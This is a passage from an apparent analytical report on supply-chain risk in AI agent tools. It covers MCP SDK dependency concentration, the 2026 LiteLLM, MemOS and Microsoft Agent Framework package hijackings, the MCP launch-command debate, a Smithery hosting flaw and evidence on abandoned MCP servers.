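Hu and colleagues also attached 180 known vulnerabilities to the graph. One flaw in `transformers` could affect up to 1,336 downstream packages, 10% of the total.

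The graph only partly covers agent tools. The researchers classified 644 of its packages as plugins and external tools. They also meant to exclude general-purpose software, although `pandas` was evidently included. A tiny utility such as `isexe` is therefore unlikely to appear, so we can't use the graph to count the agent tools that depend on it, directly or indirectly.

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the code behind 52 open-source language models. It searched the source files for import statements, the lines in which a Python program loads a package. This method finds packages that the code uses without declaring, but still misses transitive dependencies. The 52 repositories used 482 packages, of which 60.1% appeared in one repository and 11% in more than ten. The Gini coefficient was 0.63.

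Three packages, `torch`, `json` and `os`, each appeared in more than 40 repositories. `json` and `os` come with Python, while `torch`, a machine-learning library, is a separate download. Half of the widely used packages come with Python, so the study's measure of concentration partly reflects the choice of programming language.

Known vulnerabilities were much more concentrated than package use. Of the 890 vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues collected, 632 (71%) were in just three packages: TensorFlow, Django and Ansible. These three are not necessarily the most widely shared, because the number of repositories using a package correlated only weakly with its number of known vulnerabilities (0.15), and that correlation could easily be due to chance.

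Liu and colleagues also report that 25 of the 33 repositories with a dependency file (75.8%) allowed at least one package version with a known flaw. Elsewhere, they count 30 repositories with such a file, which would raise the share to 83%. They treated a version range as vulnerable if any version in it was, even though an installer would normally choose the newest one allowed. The percentage therefore describes what the files permit, and users may have installed flawed versions less often than it suggests.

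### Which components do agent tools really share?

The MCP SDKs are the strongest candidates for a widely shared dependency. Majeed and colleagues report that 81.1% of open-source hosts use an official SDK, but these hosts do not all depend on the same one. There are official SDKs for seven programming languages, and a bug in the Python SDK does not affect an application built on the TypeScript SDK.

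There is less evidence for servers. When Li and Gao searched npm for MCP servers, they kept only packages that depend on a known SDK, so their collection can't be used to estimate how many servers don't use one. As a rough illustration, if servers used official SDKs as often as hosts do and came in the language proportions that Guo and colleagues found, the TypeScript SDK would reach about 45% of servers and the Python SDK about 31%. Either share would be larger than that of any package on npm in 2018, when the most widely used packages reached 20% to 25% of the registry.

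*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists two security flaws in the SDKs themselves. In one, the SDK's web connection lacked protection against DNS rebinding, a technique by which a malicious website can get a visitor's browser to contact programs on the visitor's machine. In the other, certain address patterns could make the SDK's text-matching code run so long that the program stopped responding.

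Validation and web-request libraries come next. Any package that an SDK always installs, such as `pydantic` or the obscure `isexe`, reaches at least as many MCP servers as that SDK does. `axios` and `requests` are popular independently of the SDKs, but developers can choose another library to send web requests.

Model gateways, which pass requests between applications and language models, are harder to judge. They were the largest category in the graph that Hu and colleagues built, with 3,165 packages, or 23.47%. But the category's size does not show that many tools share a dependency, since many of the packages may be alternatives to one another. Only a widely used gateway, such as LiteLLM, could cause a mass failure. Gateways also matter more to hosts than to MCP servers, since the host normally calls the model.

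The highest concentration in any of these studies is on GitHub, which hosted 52,102 (99%) of the 52,539 servers that Li and Gao collected from registries that only link to code. A GitHub outage would interrupt repairs and new downloads from its repositories, but it would not stop local servers that users had already installed or remote servers running on cloud platforms. Li and Gao did not count which cloud platforms run the remote servers, so their data do not show how concentrated that hosting is. *Exposed by Design* warns that registry data is an unreliable guide to the security of deployed servers and tests live servers for that reason.

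### A dataset that could settle the question

*MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dataset large enough to replace most of these rough estimates. The dataset covers 78,302 candidate servers found through five directories, six package registries and searches of public code. For candidates on GitHub, it lists 662,693 dependencies declared in the dependency files in the main folder, with the versions each declaration accepts. The data dates from 23 June 2026.

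With a single query of this dataset, a researcher could count the servers that declare each package. The version information would also show how many servers accept any future release of an SDK and how many set an upper limit. Measuring transitive reach would take more work because the program did not read lockfiles. The researcher would have to look up each package's own dependencies on npm, PyPI and the other registries, then build a graph like the one for the six servers and use it to calculate the share of servers affected if the top k packages fail.

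Some servers have many more users than others, and the dataset could also help account for this. It includes 9,200 entries from the settings files of public projects, each naming a server that the project is set up to use. Tounoussi and colleagues matched 5,975 of these entries to a candidate server, which gave 5,138 distinct pairs of project and server. These pairs could be used to give a package more weight if many projects configure the servers that need it. But even if every pair involved a different server, this would provide weights for less than 7% of the candidates, and a settings entry does not prove that anyone runs the server.

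Some of the code searches looked for programs that import an MCP SDK, so the candidates they found would inflate the SDKs' share. The dataset records how each candidate was found, so a researcher can exclude these. Some candidates are not MCP servers, and some repositories contain several servers whose dependency files are in subfolders the program did not read. Tounoussi and colleagues checked that the files are complete and consistent, but have not yet measured how often the program identified servers correctly. A researcher would need to check a random sample by hand before trusting small differences between packages.

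Tounoussi and colleagues do not calculate any of the three measures, and no published study appears to have done so from their data.

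## What happened when widely shared components failed?

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that contained malware. LiteLLM gives programs a single interface to many companies' language models, and Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* puts its downloads at more than 95 million a month. Many developers install it on purpose, but others get it as a transitive dependency of an agent framework or an MCP server, so some of the people who received the malware had never chosen LiteLLM.

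### How attackers took over LiteLLM's releases

The attack began with Trivy, a separate program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's maintainers ran Trivy automatically in the process that tests and releases their library. A program that runs inside a release process may be able to read the credentials for publishing new versions.

In March 2026, a group known as TeamPCP compromised Trivy and stole secrets from projects that used it. Datadog Security Labs traces the campaign from Trivy through npm, the internal GitHub of Aqua Security (the company behind Trivy) and the security company Checkmarx to PyPI. The stolen secrets included a token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. Anyone with this token could upload a release without adding code to LiteLLM's public repository or passing its tests.

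Trivy would not appear in a list of LiteLLM's dependencies, because installing LiteLLM does not install Trivy. The measures of reach in the previous section would therefore give Trivy no reach among LiteLLM's users. A full estimate would have to include the software that maintainers use to build and publish their packages, and no census of agent tools covers that software.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) names Trivy as the source of the stolen token. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), which the maintainers wrote during the investigation, says only that they believe Trivy was the source. Zanki's *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain Attack* (2026) later reported that scripts designed to steal secrets had run in LiteLLM's GitHub repository around 13 March. Attackers may therefore have obtained some of the project's secrets earlier than the first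 accounts assumed, or by another route.

This finding also seems to conflict with the maintainers' assurance in March that their GitHub repository "was not compromised". The two could both be true in a narrow sense if the scripts copied secrets without changing the library's code. The maintainers checked that no malicious code had reached the main branch, but an investigation that looked only for altered code would miss a theft of credentials.

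The attackers published version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. In the first, they hid the malware in LiteLLM's gateway server code. In the second, they added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the malware could run even if the user never opened a program that used LiteLLM.

The malware searched the machine for cloud and database credentials, the SSH keys developers use to log in to other machines, and access tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many computers. It then encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the malware could also spread through Kubernetes clusters.

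### How people found it and responded

A bug in the new startup file exposed the attack by making the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) credits the discovery to Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, where a system had crashed in this way. Integrity360 dates the discovery to 11:48 UTC, 69 minutes after the first upload.

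This bug clearly helped people discover the LiteLLM attack, but Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* overstates its role by arguing that without it nobody would have noticed and the attackers would still be stealing secrets. Three days later, the same group published malicious versions of `telnyx`, a library for telephone services. PyPI received the first report of them after 1 hour 45 minutes, compared with 1 hour 19 minutes for LiteLLM. Researchers were already watching for the group by then, so the two cases are not directly comparable, but `telnyx` does show that people can find this kind of malware quickly without a crash to alert them.

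Users would have had trouble finding a warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page. Automated accounts began flooding the public discussion with hundreds of comments at 12:44 UTC, and by 13:03 someone using the owner's account had closed it as "not planned". FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very probably controlled the author's accounts. An attacker who controls a project can also control its page, which is the obvious place to report a fault.

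PyPI has a separate button for reporting malware, and 13 users used it to report LiteLLM. PyPI's staff then quarantined the project, which blocked downloads of both the malicious and the clean versions. A company that had pinned an old release could not download a fresh copy until PyPI lifted the quarantine, which it had done by 20:15 UTC. Existing installations kept working.

The maintainers and PyPI had deleted both malicious versions by 16:00 UTC. The maintainers replaced their credentials, changed who was authorised to publish, stopped publishing new versions and brought in Mandiant, Google's security investigators. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) reports that they found no sign of compromise in the previous 20 versions, and that an outside firm, Veria Labs, reviewed this work. On 30 March the maintainers published a clean version, 1.83.0, through a rebuilt release process.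 They also adopted PyPI's short-lived publishing credentials, which a later section on registries examines.

### How long were the bad versions available?

The maintainers said the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI reported 2 hours 32 minutes from first upload to quarantine. PyPI is much more likely to be right, since it imposed the quarantine itself and published the steps in between.

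The other evidence also fits PyPI's figure, which puts the quarantine at about 13:11 UTC. A 40-minute window would have closed at 11:19, half an hour before FutureSearch discovered the malware.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the bad versions of LiteLLM. If all of those happened within 40 minutes, the rate would have been almost 3,000 a minute, compared with the usual rate of about 1,700 a minute for all versions together.

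The difference matters to anyone checking whether they installed the malware. The maintainers' notice includes a community member's scripts for searching a company's automated build records for the bad versions. As published, the scripts cover only jobs between 08:00 and 12:44 UTC, which leaves out the last 27 minutes before the quarantine. If downloads arrived at a steady rate, about 21,000 of them fell in that gap. The maintainers tell users in the notice to check installations up to 16:00 UTC, which covers the whole period, but a company that relied on the unchanged scripts might have wrongly cleared some of its machines.

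### Downloads, installations and victims

Reports of the attack often led with LiteLLM's total downloads, about 95 million a month. That total counts every version, nearly all of them clean, and indicates how far a malicious release could have spread. The compromised versions were downloaded 119,000 times, about 0.13% of the monthly total. InfoQ's earlier figure of more than 40,000 covers only one compromised version.

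PyPI used its count of 119,000 installations to estimate what share of LiteLLM installations take whatever version is newest. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or roughly 1,700 a minute, which makes about 258,000 over 152 minutes. The 119,000 installations were 46% of that number, so PyPI concluded that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations did not pin a version.

That estimate holds only if downloads on a Tuesday morning run at about the weekly average rate. Trend Micro reports 3,408,615 downloads in one day around the time of the attack. At that rate, there would be about 360,000 downloads in the same 152 minutes, and the unpinned share would fall to a third. That is still a large share for a library that handles credentials for paid services.

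The estimate gives most weight to whoever installs LiteLLM most often. An automated system that builds a program from scratch after every change can download it hundreds of times a day, while a developer with a lockfile may download it once a month. The share of users who left LiteLLM unpinned may therefore differ from the estimated third or half.

The 119,000 downloads do not show how many machines were infected. Some came from repeated builds on the same system, and others probably came from security companies that download new packages to inspect them. A temporary build machine with no passwords on it held little worth stealing. But a company could have downloaded a bad version once, built it into a software image and run that image on many machines.

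Neither PyPI nor LiteLLM has published a number of confirmed victims. Mercor, which recruits people to help train AI models, told TechCrunch at the end of March that the LiteLLM compromise had affected it and thousands of other companies. Mercor could speak only for its own systems, so its "thousands" is not a count of confirmed victims. FutureSearch said that none of its own users had suffered harm. Datadog Security Labs advised treating every machine that installed a bad version as if all its credentials had leaked. This is sensible for a company deciding which credentials to replace, but counting all those machines would overstate the number of thefts.

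Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle for running the gateway, were protected because the maintainers had pinned its dependencies, so the image did not take the new versions from PyPI. Someone who built a similar bundle that morning with an unpinned install could have received the malware. The number of users who rely on a component therefore overstates how many one bad release will hit.

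### Two later hijackings

Attackers took over releases of two more agent components later in 2026. The first was MemOS, an open-source framework developed by the company MemTensor. It stores information from an agent's earlier work and retrieves it when a new request needs it. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) lists three malicious versions of an npm plugin that connects MemOS to the agent program OpenClaw, and one malicious version of the Python package `MemoryOS`.

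*首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026) dates the malicious releases to between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC on 23 September. The attackers added code to MemTensor's repositories through a maintainer's GitHub account. SafeDep, a security company cited by The Hacker News, found that this code extracted the project's npm and PyPI publishing tokens from its automated release process. LiteLLM's token, by contrast, leaked through another organisation's scanner, according to LiteLLM's maintainers.

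On npm, versions 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25 of the plugin contained the attackers' malware, while 0.1.22 and 0.1.24 were clean. 林 suggests that the attackers were testing and improving their program between releases. A user who found one recent version clean could not assume that the versions just before and after it were also clean.

Because the plugin ran inside an agent, the malware could access users' prompts as well as passwords. It ran when the agent's gateway started and each time the agent looked up a memory, and during each lookup the plugin passed it the text of the user's prompt. A company can replace a stolen password, but it can't make a customer's medical details or an unannounced contract secret again after someone steals a prompt containing them. The public reports describe the credential theft in detail but do not establish how many prompts, if any, the attackers obtained.

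The first public warning, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026), appeared at 09:16 UTC, 6 hours 53 minutes after the first malicious release. Detection took at most that long, since somebody may have noticed earlier and reported it privately. PyPI had quarantined `MemoryOS` by the time The Hacker News covered the attack that day, but the malicious npm versions were still available. When a project publishes on two registries, users of the slower one remain exposed after a public warning until that registry acts too.

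The malware could also spread as a worm, by stealing the tokens used to publish other packages and inserting itself into them. As of 26 September, nobody had observed it spreading beyond MemTensor's packages. These accounts don't include the number of downloads or victims. They mention about 11,500 GitHub stars, but many people who star a project never install it.

The second hijacking hit Microsoft Agent Framework, a kit for building agents. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) describes two malicious versions of its `agent-framework` package on PyPI. Version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC on 17 November, and version 1.26.2 followed 33 minutes later. As in the second LiteLLM release, a startup file ran the malware every time Python started. The malware collected many kinds of credentials but concentrated on those for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The second version looked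 for more credentials and used different file names, so a search for traces of the first would miss it.

Nobody has publicly confirmed how the attackers got in. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) noted on 22 November that Microsoft had not explained it. The project's repository has no release numbered 1.26.1, and its main branch contains none of the malicious code. Legitimate releases come in two file formats, alongside a matching version of a companion package, but 1.26.1 came in only one format and still required the companion's old version. From these differences, Read infers that someone may have built it outside the normal process and uploaded it straight to PyPI. Earlier in the year, attackers had used a stolen PyPI token to hijack another Microsoft package, `durabletask`, but Read found no link between the two incidents.

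PyPI removed both versions quickly. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* says the exposure ended at roughly 21:20 UTC, and Read found both versions gone as of 21:30. The first version was available for 45 to 55 minutes, about a third as long as LiteLLM's was.

This is the only one of the three attacks with a firm upper limit on the number of victims, because the attackers chose a poor place to send the stolen data. They used a free public service that records incoming web requests, and Read confirmed that the service had captured no more than 50. The malware had no other way to send data, so the attackers received at most 50 batches. The number of victims may be lower, since one machine could send several batches and some may have come from researchers testing the malware. But a single batch could contain working credentials for a company's cloud account,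 so the losses could be large even if there were few victims.

### Why the size of the harm differed so much

The number of bad downloads depends roughly on three things:

bad downloads ≈ downloads per minute × minutes available × share of installations that take the new version

For LiteLLM, the formula gives 1,700 × 152 × 0.46, or about 119,000. This necessarily matches PyPI's total, because PyPI calculated the 0.46 from that total. The formula is more useful for Agent Framework, which has no published count. Its 41,000 downloads a week average about four a minute, so all versions together would have had only 180 to 220 downloads while the malware was available. If 40% to 50% of those were of the newest version, the malicious releases had about 100 downloads. That is consistent with the limit of 50 captured batches, especially since some downloaded copies would never have been run.

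The bad LiteLLM versions were available about three times as long as Microsoft's, but LiteLLM's download rate was about 400 times as high, which accounts for most of the difference in scale. If PyPI had removed the LiteLLM versions as fast as it removed Microsoft's, the formula would still give about 40,000 bad downloads.

Having more users did not lead to faster detection in these cases, although it is often argued to make software safer. PyPI took less time to remove the Agent Framework versions than to receive its first report about LiteLLM, which has many times more downloads. One likely reason is that much of the detection no longer depends on ordinary users. PyPI works with security researchers who regularly scan packages, and they can examine a rarely used package as easily as a popular one.

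Three attacks are too few to show that detection is getting faster. Automation also does not ensure speed, because an automatic rule still depends on people sending the reports that trigger it. In March, PyPI quarantined `telnyx` automatically after enough reports from people it trusts, but this took 1 hour 57 minutes from the first report. The same step took 1 hour 12 minutes for LiteLLM.

All of these exposures were short compared with how long most software can safely wait for an update. PyPI suggests a release delay of three days, which would have kept out every malicious version of LiteLLM and Agent Framework. A later section considers the drawbacks of such a delay.

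### Is the MCP launch command a flaw?

The three hijackings involved malicious code, but in April 2026 the security company OX Security reported a danger in code that was working as its authors intended. The official MCP SDKs start a local server by running whatever launch command is in the configuration, so an attacker who can change the configuration can choose a program for the machine to run.

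Whether this is dangerous depends on who writes the configuration. In the office agent from the first section, an employee enters the command that starts the database server in a settings file, and the host runs it on that employee's computer. An attacker who could edit that file would usually have access to the employee's account already, so they would gain little from the SDK.

Suppose another company offers a website where customers can build their own agents. The site has a form for adding an MCP server, and it passes the SDK whatever the customer types. The same SDK code as before now runs a stranger's command on the website's own machine, where the company may keep other customers' data and the keys to its cloud account.

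OX Security estimated that the problem affected software with more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 running instances. The download total covers the packages that the firm considered affected, including programs such as the office agent, where only the owner can change the launch command. As LiteLLM's figures showed, such a total also counts repeated installations by the same systems.

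The figure of "up to" 200,000 instances is more useful, but it is an upper limit. The firm counted about 7,000 servers reachable from the public internet, so most of the 200,000 would have to be on private networks or users' own machines, where outsiders can't easily count them. Even the public count is weak evidence of how many servers are vulnerable, because a server is vulnerable only if someone untrusted can get a command into its configuration. A sound estimate would require testing a random sample of deployed applications to see how many allow this.

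Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected and that developers who use the SDKs are responsible for checking the input they pass to them. There is a good technical reason for this position. A launch command is meant to start a program, and the SDK cannot check whether the person who supplied the command had permission to do so, because only the application can identify its users.

The SDK also could not solve the problem with a list of approved commands. Many legitimate servers start through npm's launcher, `npx`, so blocking it would break them. A list that allowed `npx` could still stop crude attacks, but an attacker who controlled the package name could run their own code.

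The case against Anthropic's position is that many separate teams made the same mistake. OX Security found project after project that exposed the launch command to strangers, and several then fixed it, including LiteLLM, the document assistant DocsGPT and the application builder Bisheng. Carelessness would probably explain a single case, but with this many, the interface the projects share is probably too easy to misuse.

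Each project had to learn of the danger, write its own fix and persuade its users to install it. An abandoned project will do none of this. Since most open-source hosts use an official SDK, a safer default there would reach most new applications at once. For example, the SDK could refuse to start a local server unless the developer had explicitly stated that the configuration came from a trusted source. Developers could still be wrong about the source, and the change would break some existing programs, as version 2.0 of the Python SDK did. But they would have to consider whether the source can be trusted before releasing their application.

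Anthropic is therefore right that the SDKs do what they should with a trusted command and that no filter inside them can replace an application's own checks, but OX Security is also right that leaving all the checking to developers repeatedly produces the same flaw. OX Security's headline numbers measure how widely people use the SDKs. Only some of those uses let an outsider supply the command, so the numbers do not measure how often the flaw has occurred.

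Using a variety of SDKs would help less here than against a malicious release, because any library that starts local servers has to run a launch command. A team that wrote its own library would face the same danger, and might make the same mistake without warnings from a shared project.

### One hosting platform, thousands of servers

Servers that share no code can also fail together. Smithery, one of the marketplaces in Guo and colleagues' crawl, both lists MCP servers and runs them for their developers. In October 2025, the security company GitGuardian described a flaw in how Smithery prepared these servers to run. A person who submitted a server could make the platform read files outside that server's folder, including one that held a credential for the cloud service where Smithery ran its customers' servers.

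The credential gave far more access than the task required. It controlled more than 3,000 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers. An attacker could have run code on them and collected the keys that users sent through them. GitGuardian reported the flaw privately in June 2025, Smithery fixed it that month, and neither found evidence that anyone had exploited it.

A census of packages would have missed this danger, because two of the servers could have been written in different languages, with separate maintainers and no shared dependencies, and the same credential would still have given access to both. Pinning would not have protected their users either, because the weak point was the machine the servers ran on. But Smithery could fix the flaw for every server at once, without waiting for 3,000 developers to install an update.

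The five cases differ in what has been measured. The LiteLLM case has a download count and the Agent Framework case has a limit on stolen data, but most of the other figures describe how many people could have been harmed.

| Case | Cause | Reach | Duration | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Stolen publishing token, probably obtained through Trivy | About 95 million downloads a month, all versions | 2 hours 32 minutes until quarantine | Over 119,000 downloads of the bad versions; no total for victims |
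| MemOS, September 2026 | Publishing tokens stolen from the project's own release process | No download figure; about 11,500 GitHub stars | Up to 6 hours 53 minutes until public warning; longer on npm | No count of victims; no onward spread seen by 26 September |
| Agent Framework, November 2026 | Unconfirmed; probably a direct upload to PyPI | About 190,000 downloads a month, all versions | 45 to 55 minutes | At most 50 batches of stolen data |
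| MCP launch commands, reported April 2026 | Applications that let outsiders supply a command for the SDK to run | OX Security's estimate: 150 million downloads, up to 200,000 instances | Until each application adds its own check | No count of break-ins |
| Smithery, 2025 | Flaw in the hosting platform that exposed a powerful credential | More than 3,000 hosted applications | Start unknown; repaired in June 2025 | No evidence of exploitation |

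## How many agent tools are abandoned or poorly maintained?

No published study appears to have measured how many MCP servers are abandoned. Researchers have instead counted signs of abandonment, and their estimates depend heavily on the sign used. Roughly 1% of server projects seem to have an archived repository, meaning the owner has made the code read-only, while more than half have had no update in the past 90 days.

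### What counts as abandoned?

Outsiders can't observe whether a project is abandoned, because that depends on whether anyone would act on a fault report. They have to rely on indirect signs, all of which can make a maintained project look abandoned or the reverse.

| Sign | Can wrongly flag a project when | Can miss an abandoned project when |
|---|---|---|
| No recent commit (saved change to the code) | The tool is finished and needs no changes | An automated account still updates its dependencies |
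| Archived repository | Development has moved to another repository | The owner loses interest without archiving it |
| Unanswered issues (public reports from users) | The maintainer replies by email or chat | Nobody has reported anything |
| Dead link to the repository | The owner has made the code private but still runs the server | The old code stays online |
| Failing endpoint | The server is restarting or has moved | The hosting platform keeps old code running |
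| Explicit notice | Another team has taken over | The owner leaves without a word |

Commit dates are especially misleading for small tools. Once a server that only converts Celsius to Fahrenheit works, its developer has no reason to change it, so two years without a commit don't show whether they still read bug reports. Many MCP servers are also small. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a typical popular server had about 925 lines of code in nine files. It had also received only two issues, too few to show how reliably its maintainer responds.

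*A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) classed every repository without open issues as inactive. This rule, along with filters for archived repositories and projects with few contributors, commits or stars, removed 1,301 repositories and left 473. The rule suited researchers who needed fault reports, but it would exclude a project whose maintainer had promptly closed every report.

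A finished tool still depends on other people's software, which keeps changing. A finished server can look identical to an abandoned one from outside until a change such as version 2.0 of the Python SDK breaks it. How the maintainers respond is therefore better evidence of whether the project is abandoned than the date of its last commit. A researcher could list the servers that version 2.0 broke and count how many had a repaired version three months later.

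Archiving is more reliable evidence of abandonment, because owners have to do it deliberately, but few do. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) collected 124,267 distinct server projects from 17 marketplaces and grouped tools that do the same job. Only 2.36% of pairs of projects within the same group differed in whether the repository was archived. If archiving is about equally common in every group, roughly 1.2% of projects are archived.

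Measuring recent activity gives a very different result. Tang and colleagues report that developers had uploaded changes within the previous 90 days to 47.5% of the repositories that offer the only known tool for some job, and to 39.3% of the others. More than half of the repositories had therefore received no changes in that time. The true share of abandoned projects probably lies between these extremes, but the range is too wide to be very useful.

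### Are most marketplace listings worthless?

Guo and colleagues concluded that more than half of the listings in their 2025 crawl of six marketplaces were invalid or low-value. Of 16,950 server listings, 8,060 (47.6%) passed their filter. The paper describes the rest as a mixture of abandoned projects, placeholders and other low-value entries, but does not give the number of each. The breakdown matters because abandoned tools, unlike unused templates, may have users who still need them.

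The filter's rules also called for a description file and at least five source files, and it flagged smaller projects for review. Some of the rejected servers may therefore have been small but good.

Tang and colleagues used looser rules, rejecting a listing mainly if its repository was inaccessible, was empty or contained only documentation. They counted 368,754 of 414,733 listings (88.9%) as valid. The two studies cover several of the same marketplaces, so their results can be compared directly.

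| Marketplace | Valid in Guo and colleagues' crawl, 2025 | Valid in Tang and colleagues' collection, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MCP.so | 43.4% | 89.2% |
| MCP Market | 26.4% | 94.3% |
| PulseMCP | 59.5% | 97.0% |
| Smithery | 38.3% | 28.1% |

Growth alone can't explain the difference. MCP Market had about 16,000 more listings in the later study, but even if all of these were valid and nobody had removed any old ones, the share under the stricter rules would have risen only to about 65%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the rules. Smithery is the exception, perhaps because it hosts servers itself and a hosted server doesn't need a public repository.

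A search of GitHub gives almost the same result as the looser rules. Of the 148,919 MCP-related repositories that Chidambaram and colleagues found in June 2026, 11.3% were empty, had no commits after their creation or contained no code. The researchers then required at least three stars, three contributors or 50 commits, which removed another 98,408 repositories and left 22% of the original collection.

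About one listing in ten leads to nothing usable. The claim that most listings are worthless depends on the quality threshold a researcher chooses. Star and contributor counts are questionable measures of quality, since a developer can maintain a tool carefully for years without attracting stars or other contributors.

### The servers that were idle before MCP existed

Guo and colleagues also found that, of the 8,060 servers that passed the filter, 40.9% had been updated within the previous 90 days, 37.2% had last been updated between 90 days and a year earlier, and 21.9% had been inactive for more than a year. The last figure corresponds to about 1,765 servers.

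That figure can't be right. Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024, 291 days before the crawl ended on 12 September 2025, so a server that had been idle for more than a year would have received its last change before the protocol was public. The figure also conflicts with the filter's 12-month rule, as noted earlier.

There are several possible explanations:

- Some listings may have linked to the wrong repository, such as an old library for the service that the server connects to.
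- The program may have recorded a different date, such as when the owner created the repository.
- Missing dates may have become very old default dates, a common error in data processing.
- The category may have the wrong label, for example if "more than a year" should have been "more than six months".

The paper doesn't contain enough detail to choose between these explanations. Wrong links seem the least likely to explain the whole figure, because they would have to affect about a fifth of the sample, whereas one programming or labelling mistake could produce all of it.

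In the later, independent GitHub search, Chidambaram and colleagues found that only 426 (0.3%) of 132,153 MCP-related repositories with code had no activity since 1 January 2025. If the 1,765 servers had really been untouched since before September 2024, more than 1,300 of them must later have become active again, disappeared or been missed by the search. The search excluded archived repositories, but there were so few of those that archiving is unlikely to account for the gap.

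However, the 0.3% does not show that MCP projects are healthy, because few of them existed early enough to have been inactive since the start of 2025. The number of new repositories began growing rapidly only in February of that year. A project that started in March 2025 and ended in April would not be among the 426.

The 21.9% is therefore not a usable estimate of long-term abandonment. It also casts some doubt on the other two figures, which presumably come from the same dates. If only the dates in the oldest group are wrong, its servers could belong in either of the other groups, and the share updated in the previous 90 days could be anywhere from 40.9% to 62.8%. Tang and colleagues found 39% to 47% a year later, which suggests that the lower part of this range is more plausible.

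Even with accurate dates, judging maintenance by recent activity makes a young population of servers look better maintained than it is. If half of all servers are less than 90 days old, at least half will have an update from the past 90 days, even if every developer abandoned their server the day after publishing it. This matters for MCP because the monthly number of new repositories in Chidambaram and colleagues' filtered collection peaked as late as March 2026.

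### Why popular servers look healthy

The most favourable evidence comes from Hasan and colleagues' study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers. It reports 5.5 commits a week for these servers, compared with 2.5 for traditional projects. Issues took 5.6 days to resolve, compared with 4.0 for traditional projects and 25 in an earlier study of machine-learning projects. The researchers concluded that MCP servers show healthy early development.

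These figures cover only 583 of the 1,899 servers, because the researchers removed every repository with fewer than ten stars. This is a reasonable way to exclude toy projects, but it probably also excludes most abandoned prototypes. Of the 583 servers, 61 were official integrations from companies and other organisations, which are more likely than hobbyists to have staff to maintain them.

The servers were also extremely new. The researchers stopped collecting them on 20 March 2025, less than four months after MCP's release. A typical server had about 36 commits in total, or six to seven weeks of work at 5.5 commits a week. Developers make many changes while they are building something, so a high commit rate at this age doesn't show whether they will still be working on it a year later. The comparison projects were generally older, with a median age of 1.9 years for those used to compare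 stars and 6.8 years for those used to compare forks (copies that other developers make).

The projects' young age also affects the issue figures, since no issue in a four-month-old project can have waited a year for an answer. The term "resolution time" suggests that the researchers measured only closed issues. If so, the figures leave out ignored reports, and a maintainer who fixed one fault in two days and ignored nine others would have a resolution time of two days.

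The paper calls these figures medians, but it gives a median of 36.3 commits across 583 projects. Because 583 is an odd number, the median would have to be a whole number. The figure must come from some other calculation, so small differences from the comparison projects don't mean much.

A typical server had two contributors. According to the paper's introduction, this equals the figure for traditional software, but in its detailed comparison it matches only the figure for machine-learning projects, while general open-source projects have 41. If one of a server's two maintainers leaves, there may be nobody to review the other's changes or to take over if the other leaves too.

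Hasan and colleagues' results are consistent with much worse figures from later and broader samples. A project can receive five commits a week in its second month and none in its eighth. Their study is good evidence that many early, popular servers had active developers in spring 2025, but it can't show how long they stayed.

### Fresh code and missing repositories

The official MCP registry has some of the most recently updated code in any of these collections. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found that the median repository was last changed 16 days before the August 2026 snapshot. But it also found that 2,548 of the 17,190 servers with a usable GitHub link (14.8%) pointed to repositories that no longer existed at that address.

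The 16-day median excludes the missing repositories because they have no update date. If all of them are counted as out of date, the share updated in the previous 16 days falls from half to about 43%. That share is still high, but the registry's records go back only to September 2025, so even its oldest entries had been listed for less than a year.

A missing repository is stronger evidence of trouble than an inactive one, but it doesn't prove that the project was abandoned. The owner may have made the code private and kept the server running. If the server runs locally, its package may also remain available from npm or PyPI after the repository is gone, but users lose the usual place to read the code and report faults.

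### Remote servers that stop answering

Researchers can test whether a remote server still works. The best evidence of change over time comes from *MCPEvol-Bench*, which tested 1,869 remote servers every week for about three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the last, so the number of working servers fell by about 28%.

The paper's introduction describes this decline as 20.7% of remote servers being unavailable, but the share of working servers actually fell by 20.7 percentage points. More than a quarter of the servers failed the first test, and 48% were not working by the last week.

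The errors suggest that many of these servers had not simply been switched off. The two main ones were "Bad Request" (18.9%) and "Internal Server Error" (16.7%). "Bad Request" normally means that something received the message and rejected it as invalid. This can happen when a developer changes what a server requires and the tester keeps sending the old kind of request, in which case the failure would result from active development. "Internal Server Error" means that something went wrong on the server's side, which is more worrying but could still be temporary.

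All the servers came from Smithery, so a change to that platform could have broken many of them at once. The decline is therefore stronger evidence of lost reliability than of abandonment, and it may not apply to servers on other platforms.

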